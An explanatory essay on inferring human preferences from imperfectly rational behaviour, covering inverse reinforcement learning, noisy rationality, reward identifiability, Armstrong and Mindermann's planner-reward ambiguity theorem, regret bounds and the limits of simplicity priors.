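# Inferring human preferences from imperfectly rational behaviour, and the problem of preference override

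## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it to predict how buyers will respond to a new tax. Designers of artificial intelligence use it because nobody can write down in full what people want a machine to do for them. It is difficult because the same behaviour can fit different preferences. For example, a person who says they want to exercise may watch television every evening. They may actually prefer television, or they may want to exercise and fail to act on it. An assistant that recorded every evening for a year still could not tell from the record alone whether to queue up another series or book a gym class.

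### States, rewards and values

A small model makes the two readings exact. A *state* is the situation the person is in, and an *action* is something they can do in it. The model has two states, unfit and fit, and two actions each evening, exercise and television. Exercise leaves the person fit the next day, and television leaves them unfit. A *policy* is a rule that says what the person does in every state, including states that never occur. "Television when unfit, television when fit" is a policy, even though someone who starts out unfit and follows it will never be fit.

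A *reward function* represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. Suppose television is worth 1 on any evening, while exercise is worth −2 when the person is unfit and 2 when they are fit. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it brings on average from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. If each evening counts nine tenths as much as the one before, watching television every evening has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For an unfit person who becomes fit after one evening of exercise, exercising every evening brings a reward of −2 on the first evening and 2 on each later one, for a value of −2 + 18 = 16.

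*Regret* is the value a person loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as $V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$, the best value available from state $s$ under reward function $R$ minus the value of the policy $\pi$ that the person follows. For the person on the sofa it is 16 − 10 = 6. If one number changes, so that exercise is worth −2 even to someone fit, television becomes the best policy and the regret falls to zero, but the person's observed behaviour stays the same.

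### From choice to want

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without appeal to satisfaction or any other inner state. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another has *revealed a preference* for the first. Samuelson required only that choices be consistent, so the same shopper should not, at other prices, buy the second basket when the first is affordable.

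We can infer what the shopper wants from this pattern of purchases only if we assume that people choose what they want from the options available to them. Under that assumption, the person on the sofa prefers television because they watched it when the gym was open, and their own statements about exercise don't count.

Exercise also differs from a basket of goods because its benefits come later. Econometricians extended the approach to sequences of choices in the 1980s, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). The paper uses Denmark's tax on new cars to show why estimating preferences can be useful even when forecasting behaviour is easier. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past sales do not show what buyers would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences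 under the high tax and used them to compute how the car market would look under other rates.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. An IRL algorithm starts from the observed behaviour and searches for the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

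They assumed a perfectly rational person. In every state, then, the observed action must lead to at least as much value as any alternative, and each such comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

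$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, $P_\pi$ is the same table under the observed policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.9 above). The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of following the policy from each state. The left side is therefore how much better it is to go where the policy leads than where $a$ leads.

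The same reasoning works for the evenings at home, where rewards depend on actions too. Television every evening is optimal if and only if exercise is worth no more than television in either state. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that assigns zero to everything and so makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell chose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This rule gives a single answer, but nothing about the person makes that reward function the true one.

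Real people are also inconsistent, and often no interesting reward function makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the demand for optimality with a probability distribution over whole paths. They described each path $\zeta$ by a list of features $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for distributions whose average features match those of the observed paths. Many distributions do. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match:

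$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The weights $\theta$ measure how much the person cares about each feature, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. This is a useful gain in prediction, but weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, because quite different weights can produce the same predicted turns. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger, later version for Google Maps, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million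 trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Noisy rationality

The exponential rule has become the usual way to model imperfect people. Applied to one action at a time, it reads

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. As $\beta$ grows they approach perfect rationality. This is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality.

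For the unfit person for whom exercise has the higher value, exercise tonight is worth 16, and television tonight with exercise from tomorrow is worth 1 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.4. The gap is 0.6, so at $\beta = 1$ the odds in favour of exercise are $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8 to 1, and the person exercises on 65% of such evenings. At $\beta = 5$, the person exercises on 95% of them.

An observer who sees a person choose television over exercise on nine evenings out of ten can apply the formula in reverse, taking the logarithm of the odds, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and concluding that the person values television more by 2.2/$\beta$. The behaviour determines only the product of $\beta$ and this difference in value, so the observer cannot distinguish a weak preference followed reliably from a strong one followed with frequent errors. For any positive $\beta$, the formula also assigns the higher value to the more frequent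 action. It therefore cannot describe someone who prefers exercise but mostly watches television, which makes it a poor guide to people whose errors consistently favour one option.

The rule can give different probabilities depending on whether it is applied to whole paths or to individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which start on the same road. The path version gives each route a probability of one third, while the action version gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two roads, one of which later splits into two routes.

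Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. Econometricians treat it as influences that the person sees and the observer does not, such as a sore knee or a good film, and assume the person always makes the best choice. The maximum-entropy tradition instead adds a term to the person's objective that favours varied behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts, suitably scaled, give identical choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them. A third account, in Bayesian versions of IRL, treats the noise as error, and it gives the same probabilities as the other two for a choice with no later consequences. One evening of exercise in a month of television may be a mistake or a sensible response to a dull schedule.

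### What stays ambiguous when the person is rational

Even if the noisy-rationality formula correctly describes the person, and the observer knows $\beta$, the discount factor and the person's complete policy, several reward functions still fit that policy.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh compare the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) with (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), obtained by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. A rational person with either set of rewards makes the same choices in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity and recommend ignoring it. If the person is noisily rational and $\beta$ is known, the scale of the rewards can also be determined, and only the added constant remains unknown.

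*Potential shaping* is less innocent. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and replace the reward function by

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over where the action may lead. The person receives a credit for heading into a state and pays it back on the next move, so the comparison between actions never changes. With $\Phi$ = 10 for fit and 0 for unfit, the rewards from the evening example become:

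| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | Exercise | −2 | 7 |
| Unfit | Television | 1 | 1 |
| Fit | Exercise | 2 | 1 |
| Fit | Television | 1 | −9 |

Someone with the original numbers dislikes starting to exercise but puts up with it for the sake of later evenings, while someone with the shaped numbers loves the first session for its own sake. The two people behave identically at every level of $\beta$.

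Kang sets out the general result, which goes back to work in econometrics, that two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy in a single environment if and only if they differ by shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much the policy leaves undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so $n$ numbers remain free, one for each state.

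The two people behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose an injury means that exercise no longer makes anyone fit, so that both actions leave the person unfit the next day and only the immediate rewards matter. At $\beta = 1$, the original rewards predict exercise on about 5% of evenings and the shaped rewards predict it on more than 99%. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that reward functions that make identical predictions about past behaviour can make different predictions under new conditions. The problem here comes from averaging the credit into the reward for an action under the old conditions. Cao and colleagues note that shaping tied to the state the person actually reaches leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

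The injury example also suggests how to resolve the ambiguity. The observer can learn the immediate rewards from evenings when exercise has no later effect, then compare those evenings with ordinary ones to work out how much the person values being fit. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental*, because further experiments remove it. They show that if the observer can set up any environment, a small number of experiments is enough to recover a perfectly rational person's reward function, up to the choice of units. Cao and colleagues prove that for a noisily rational person, two sufficiently different environments are enough, as are two different discount factors in the same environment. Noise of a known form helps here because the frequencies of the person's choices show how much better one option is than another, whereas a perfect maximiser's choices show only which is best.

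Recent work has tried to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the environment in which to watch the expert next, favouring the one expected to be most informative. The algorithm learned an equally transferable reward function from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

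Where experiments are impossible, econometricians usually assume a value for the reward of one action in each state. Kang calls this a normalisation that rules out no preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about explaining past choices, and Rawat and Rust are right about prediction. Setting the reward of television to zero whether the person is fit or injured never makes the model match past evenings less well. But if the person enjoys television less when fit, the model's predictions for evenings when the person is injured can be wrong.

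All of these remedies take the person's rationality as given. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who is optimal up to noise of a known size, and their guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the expert departs from this assumption. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such people introduce a further ambiguity, which observing them in more environments may not remove. For example, someone who wants to exercise but reliably fails to may fail in every environment where they are observed. This leaves open what behaviour can reveal about a person's wants when the observer does not know how well the person acts on them.

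## Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

A model of someone who wants to exercise but watches television needs both a reward function and a description of how the person gets from wanting to doing. Armstrong and Mindermann call this second unknown the *planner*. They prove that an observer who knows everything about someone's behaviour, but nothing else, cannot rule out any reward function.

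### Planners and compatible pairs

A planner $p$ is a map from reward functions to policies. For any reward function $R$, the policy $p(R)$ is what a person whose wants are described by $R$ and whose way of deciding is described by $p$ would do in every state. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A perfectly rational planner maps each reward function to the policy with the highest value. A *greedy* planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward and ignores later rewards.

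A hypothesis about a person is then a *planner-reward pair* $(p, R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann write the observed policy as $\dot\pi$ and call a pair *compatible* with it if

$$p(R) = \dot\pi.$$

In the evening example, the observed policy is to watch television whether unfit or fit. Suppose the person is a would-be exerciser, with a reward of 1 for television and a reward for exercise of −2 when unfit and 2 when fit. With these rewards, the rational planner produces exercise every evening, so that pair is not compatible with the observed policy. The greedy planner produces television when unfit (1 against −2) but exercise when fit (2 against 1), so that pair is not compatible either. An observer who had only seen the person unfit could not have ruled out the greedy pair.

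A planner with a hurdle does fit. It counts the later evenings correctly, but the person exercises only if exercise is ahead by more than 5. Under these rewards, exercise is ahead by 0.6 when the person is unfit and by 4.6 when they are fit, so they watch television in both states. The hurdle represents the inertia of someone who knows exercise would be better for them but watches television anyway.

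In practice, an observer sees only some of a person's behaviour and must guess the rest. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This observer can already predict every action, so further observation would add nothing. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong supposes that the observer has even studied the wiring of the person's brain, but uses the wiring only to work out the policy.

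The assumption covers more than it may seem to. Saying "I want to exercise" is also an action, so the policy already includes the person's answer to any question about their wants. The state can include the person's history, so that the policy reflects habits and learning, and a description of the environment, so that it covers how the person would behave elsewhere. The experiments that resolve the ambiguity for a rational person therefore add no information here.

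### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that turns every reward function into $\pi$. Then $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$.

The proof takes one line because the definition allows any map to count as a planner. The theorem also covers the planner, which behaviour constrains slightly more than it constrains the reward. A planner remains possible if it produces the observed policy from at least one reward function. Seeing someone spend one evening watching television rules out a planner under which people always exercise, regardless of what they want, but it does not rule out the rational planner, since some people do prefer television.

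Observing behaviour excluded the would-be exerciser with either a rational or a greedy planner. But observation can only exclude combinations of a planner and a reward function, so any particular reward function can always be kept by changing the planner.

### Pairs built from the policy alone

The planner in the proof belongs to one of three *degenerate pairs*, which Armstrong and Mindermann build mechanically from the policy.

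The *indifferent* planner $p_\pi$ maps every reward function to the policy $\pi$. Paired with the reward function 0, it describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex.

The greedy planner $p_g$ fits the person's behaviour if we assume that they want only to do what they actually do. Let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if $a$ is the action that their policy $\pi$ takes in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner picks the action with reward 1, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. A fully rational planner gives the same policy, because following $\pi$ earns the maximum reward at every step. This explanation implies that people never make mistakes, and that someone who locks themselves out of the house wanted to be locked out.

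The remaining degenerate pair uses a double negative. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Combined with $-R_\pi$, which gives −1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else, it again yields $\pi$:

$$(-p_g)(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi.$$

This person dislikes everything they do and does it for that reason.

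The person's regret is zero with the indifferent planner and zero reward, or with the greedy planner and $R_\pi$. With the anti-greedy planner, they get −1 at every step when another action would have given 0, so their regret is 0 − (−1) = 1 per step. Armstrong and Mindermann give it as −1 in a footnote to their paper, but this must be a sign error, because regret as they define it cannot be negative.

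The double negative also works on pairs that nobody would call degenerate. If $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \dot\pi,$$

so $(-p, -R)$ is compatible too. Every sensible account of a person has a counterpart in which they want the exact opposite and are exactly as bad at avoiding it as they were at getting it. Engineers run into this when they try to learn both parts at once. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers training a planner and a set of rewards jointly on observed policies, and finds that nothing distinguishes a person who maximises a reward function from one who minimises its negative. The proposed algorithm therefore starts from a planner already trained to be optimal.

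### The same behaviour, different help

The list below shows four of the pairs that fit the evenings of television, each with the routine that would serve the person best if that pair were true.

| Planner | Reward function | What the person does | Best routine for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle: exercises only if it is ahead by more than 5 | Television 1; exercise −2 when unfit, 2 when fit | Television every evening | Exercise every evening |
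| Negated hurdle: reverses all rewards, then applies the hurdle | Television −1; exercise 2 when unfit, −2 when fit | Television every evening | Exercise when unfit, television when fit |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Television every evening | Any |
| Greedy | Television 1; exercise 0 | Television every evening | Television every evening |

An assistant that accepted the hurdle pair would book gym classes, and one that accepted the greedy pair would queue up another series. If the indifferent pair were true, nothing the assistant did would matter to the person.

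Under the negated pair, the person enjoys the first session of exercise and dislikes the later ones, so the assistant should get them to the gym when they are unfit and keep them away once they are fit. They would then exercise every other evening. For the would-be exerciser, this is the worst possible routine, with a value of about −5.8 compared with 16 for exercising every evening, because they would keep repeating the unpleasant first session without ever enjoying the benefit.

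The anti-greedy pair, which the table leaves out, would lead the assistant to book a class every evening, as the hurdle pair does. It gives the right answer here only because there are two actions and the person always takes the wrong one. It would assign a low reward to eating and sleeping if it were applied to the rest of the person's life.

In science it is usually harmless for two theories to make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but an engineer could build the same satellite using either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI that maximised one would act quite differently from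 an AI that maximised the other. As a comment below the post points out, someone who drinks a lot of coffee may want it, or may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it.

This difference is also an answer to a NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, who pointed out that ambiguity about rewards was well known and that existing methods performed well enough without recovering the true reward function. That is a fair defence when the aim is to imitate the person, as when a program learns to drive like a good driver. It is much weaker when the aim is to help the person do better, because what counts as "better" differs between the compatible pairs.

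A reader of Armstrong's post made a more direct objection. The reader had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning. If their reward function were the negative of the plausible one, they would have preferred to stab themselves, so this single example seems enough to rule it out. But the negated reward paired with a negated planner also predicts the sandwich. Ruling out that pair requires knowing that people do not want to be stabbed, and the reader brought that knowledge to the example. Armstrong replied that such judgements easily remove any particular absurd reward function but leave a great many others. The two did not agree on how many such judgements would be enough.

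### How much an assistant can lose

The ambiguity matters more if no course of action is reasonably good under every candidate reward function, which *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) showed to be the case in a closely related setting. The paper considers a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty. The sensor gives its maximum reading whenever the robot stands in the shower, which could be because standing there is valuable or because the water has short-circuited the sensor. If any fault is possible, then every true reward function has an opposite that would produce exactly the same readings through a sensor that reversed it.

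Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so their mirror image of $R$ is $1 - R$. Armstrong and Mindermann use rewards between −1 and 1, so theirs is $-R$. In their version, the planner takes the place of the fault, and the proof is short.

Let $\pi$ now be the policy that an assistant carries out on the person's behalf. Write $V_R^{\pi}$ for its value under $R$, $V_R^{\max}$ for the value of the best policy and $V_R^{\min}$ for the value of the worst. The regret under $R$ is

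$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{\max} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Replacing $R$ by $-R$ changes the sign of every value. The worst policy for $R$ becomes the best one for $-R$, with value $-V_R^{\min}$, and the assistant's policy has value $-V_R^{\pi}$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\min}.$$

Adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V_R^{\max} - V_R^{\min}.$$

The assistant's policy has dropped out of the right-hand side. Whatever the assistant does, its regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the full spread between the best and worst values, so at least one of them is half the spread or more. Now choose the reward function with the widest spread. That spread is the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function, and so

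$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

By Theorem 1, $R$ and $-R$ both remain possible after the observer has learned the person's whole policy, so watching the person does not improve the bound.

For someone who has the would-be exerciser's rewards and starts out unfit, the best value is 16 and the worst about −5.8, a spread of 21.8. An assistant that makes the person exercise every evening has a regret of 0 if it is right about the reward function and 21.8 if the true one is its negative. Leaving the person in front of the television gives regrets of 6 and 15.8 in those two cases. The safest choice is to toss a coin at the start between the best routine and the worst, which still gives an average regret of 10.9, half the spread, in both cases.

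The bound describes the worst case but not how likely that case is. An assistant that is nearly certain the person does not have the negated rewards is justified in booking the gym class, but that certainty cannot come from the observed behaviour.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, since an unrestricted planner plays the same role as an unrestricted sensor fault. The reviewer was right about the mathematics, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the two results analogous. Their contribution here is to show that the problem arises even when every sensor works properly, because a person's own decisions can distort the evidence about what they want.

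### Where assumptions about the planner enter

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for each reward function and updates it by asking how likely the observed policy would be if that reward function were true. This likelihood depends on the planner. If the observer's beliefs about the planner do not depend on the reward function, it is

$$P(\dot\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\dot\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

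For planners that produce a single policy for each reward function, $P(\dot\pi \mid R, p)$ is 1 if $p(R) = \dot\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of a reward function is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn it into the observed behaviour, so it is undefined without the prior $P(p)$.

Suppose the observer initially thinks the person is either the would-be exerciser or a television lover, with equal probability. For the television lover, exercise is worth −2 whether fit or unfit. The planner is either rational or has the hurdle. The television lover watches television with either planner, so the likelihood of that behaviour is 1. The would-be exerciser watches television only with the hurdle, so the likelihood is the observer's prior probability of the hurdle. If that was 10%, the probability that the person wants to exercise falls from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If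 it was 90%, the probability falls only to 47%. If the observer ruled out the hurdle from the start, as the theory of revealed preference does, it falls to zero. All three observers have seen the same behaviour, and since they already know the whole policy, more evidence of this kind will not bring their estimates closer.

The negated pairs cause a more drastic failure. An observer with no view about whether people pursue or avoid what they want would give $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ the same prior probability. Both pairs fit the behaviour or neither does, so they remain equally probable after the observer sees it. Each reward function then cancels its negative, and every policy has an average value of zero. Even if the assistant knows exactly how the person behaves, it has no reason to choose one action over another. To avoid this, the observer must assume that people tend to act for what they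 want rather than against it. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

Limiting the list of planners is also a prior, since it gives every omitted planner a probability of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the tastes of simulated diners from their walks past cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops. The inference worked fairly well, but the list contained only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even with so short a list, some results showed only that either the choices were very noisy or the diner failed to foresee temptation, because heavy noise and weak preferences look alike here too.

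### Narrower versions of the problem

Theorem 1 allows every conceivable planner, including absurd ones. Two papers from 2026 find the same ambiguity even when they consider only a few ordinary human failings.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons used to train language models, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Standard methods read the difference in reward directly from how often people pick each answer. Xing instead writes the logarithm of the odds as

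$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. For any rewards and any level of attention, setting $\eta = \ell - \beta\Delta$ reproduces the data exactly. If 73% of people pick the first answer, the log odds are about 1. With $\beta = 1$, the first answer could be better by 3 with a default of −2 against it, or worse by 3 with a default of 4 in its favour.

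Some of the ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that the planner has no default tendencies. The difference in reward must then have the same sign as the log odds, so the more popular answer is at least as good. The observer still can't tell how much better it is, because, as with choices under noisy rationality, only the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$ can be inferred from the votes.

Attention varies between people. Xing analyses an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference between the bars on people's choices varied sixfold between participants. This variation could be measured only because the experimenter had set the angles, and so knew the correct answers without having to infer them from the choices.

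*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and who sometimes mistakes failure for success. Someone who recognises every success but takes 40% of failures for successes will think that an option that works half the time works 70% of the time. They will choose with exactly the same probabilities as someone who perceives outcomes correctly and whose option really does work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices therefore gets no evidence about which explanation is right. Unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer here does not know the environment, and so can mistake the bias for a fact about the world rather than for something the person wants.

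Biechy and colleagues also show how an observer can sometimes tell a biased person from an unbiased one. A person with confirmation bias discounts failures more heavily the more they believe in an option, so the observer can make a favoured option fail many times in a row and see whether the person keeps choosing it. An unbiased person gives up, while a biased person carries on. The test can fail for someone whose misperceptions do not depend on their beliefs. Its success is consistent with Theorem 1 because it compares two fully specified kinds of person who both want their options to succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do after a run of failures, but would still have to decide whether persistence was a mistake or something the person valued.

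### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. In the comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is", their reward function is the "ought", and getting from one to the other requires an assumption about the planner.

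How well this fits depends partly on what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading was that no evaluative conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises. On another reading, Hume denied only that strict demonstration could establish moral conclusions, and left open whether probable arguments could. Theorem 1 goes further than either reading, because without a prior over planners the observer cannot even judge one reward function more probable than another.

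The larger difficulty is that a reward function describes what someone wants, which is not an "ought". "She wants to exercise" describes a person's psychology and can be true whether or not she should exercise or anyone should help her. Hume's gap lies between what she wants and what an assistant ought to do. Theorem 1 concerns an earlier gap, between what she does and what she wants. The comparison with the invisible angels seems closer here, because several hidden causes would produce the same observations.

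Choosing a planner still involves a value judgement. Saying that a hurdle kept someone on the sofa implies that staying there was a mistake by their own standards, and so that they ought to have got up. Owain Evans used Hume's words for this purpose in a research project that the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* describes under the subtitle "Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". Its example is that people often plan worse routes than Google Maps because they cannot compare as many paths. This "ought" concerns means, in this case which road to take given where the driver wants to go. Hume may not support even this use of "ought". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he never said whether failing to take the known means to one's own end is contrary to reason, and some interpreters think he denied it.

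The comparison is therefore strongest if there is no fact about what a person wants beyond how they behave. Choosing between the hurdle and a love of television would then be a judgement about how to regard the person, which no discovery could settle. If there is such a fact, perhaps in how the person reaches their decisions, then Theorem 1 shows only that it cannot be identified from behaviour alone.

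## Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several theories fit the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. An observer who knows a person's whole policy could apply the same rule to the planner-reward pairs that fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule favours the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. They prove two of the three claims in their argument and support the third with informal reasons, which other researchers have disputed.

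### Measuring simplicity

The most general measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program, in the programming language $L$, that outputs $x$. If a person watches television every evening for a year, the record of their evenings has a low complexity, because a short program can print "television" 365 times. If they toss a coin each evening to decide whether to watch, the record almost certainly has a complexity of about 365 bits, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than a list of the results.

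A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each object a weight of $2^{-K_L(x)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. It is the usual remedy for "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose an observer has seen someone watch television on 20 evenings in a row. If the observer considers every sequence of evenings equally likely, exercise tomorrow is as probable as television, so the observer has learned nothing about tomorrow. With a simplicity prior, the observer compares "always television" with "television for 20 evenings, then exercise". The second program has to include the number 20 and an instruction to switch. If these take 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "always television".

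Theorem 1 seems to pose the same kind of problem. It treats all planners equally, so a prior that favours simple planner-reward pairs should help.

Complexity depends on the language used to measure it. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages, but that constant can be very large. For example, someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the pair that people would endorse and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, although researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

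| Claim | Name in the paper | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proposition 7 | Proved for a "reasonable" language |
| Negating both halves of a pair gives one of comparable complexity | Proposition 8 | Proved for a "reasonable" language |
| The pair that people would endorse is well above the minimum complexity | Conjecture 9 | Argued informally |

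Proposition 7 and Conjecture 9 together imply that a search for the simplest pair would not select the sensible one. Proposition 8 adds a separate problem: even if the search reached the sensible pair, the opposite pair would be about as simple. The paper's abstract presents the failure of Occam's razor as shown, but the claim that degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible one depends on Conjecture 9.

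### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

The proof of Proposition 7 relies on short programs that convert any compatible pair $(p, R)$ into a degenerate one. Each program first applies $p$ to $R$, which yields the policy $\dot\pi$. The three degenerate pairs depend only on the policy, so a wrapper of a few lines in an ordinary programming language completes the conversion. For the indifferent pair, the wrapper amounts to "ignore the reward function and follow $\dot\pi$". For the greedy pair, the planner is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

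Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, nor the negation of a pair, ever adds more than $c$ bits. Now take the simplest compatible pair and call its complexity $m$. Converting it into the indifferent pair $(p_{\dot\pi}, 0)$ adds at most $c$ bits, so

$$m \;\le\; K_L(p_{\dot\pi}, 0) \;\le\; m + c.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the indifferent pair is compatible, so it cannot be simpler than the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

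The proof follows almost immediately from the definition, so the result's interest depends on the claim that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small $c$. That claim is hard to doubt, because the conversions are the same for everyone and their length does not grow with the complexity of the person. A full description of someone's behaviour might take millions of bits, and a conversion would add perhaps a few dozen.

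The proof of Proposition 8 is just as short. Negating $(p, R)$ adds at most $c$ bits. Negating the result restores the original pair, so the original is at most $c$ bits longer than its negative.

### What "comparable" allows

Two pairs count as comparable if their complexities differ by at most $c$ bits, but they can still have very different probabilities. Under a simplicity prior, a gap of $k$ bits means odds of $2^k$ to 1, so 10 bits give about 1,000 to 1 and 20 bits about a million to 1. At eight bits per character, 20 bits is less than three characters of text.

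This limits what Proposition 7 can show by itself. If the sensible pair is the simplest of all and the indifferent wrapper adds 20 bits, the observer should favour the sensible pair by a million to one. The degenerate pairs are more probable only if the sensible pair is longer than they are, which is the claim in Conjecture 9. If that conjecture is true, a difference of only 20 bits is decisive, because it makes the sensible pair a million times less probable than a degenerate one.

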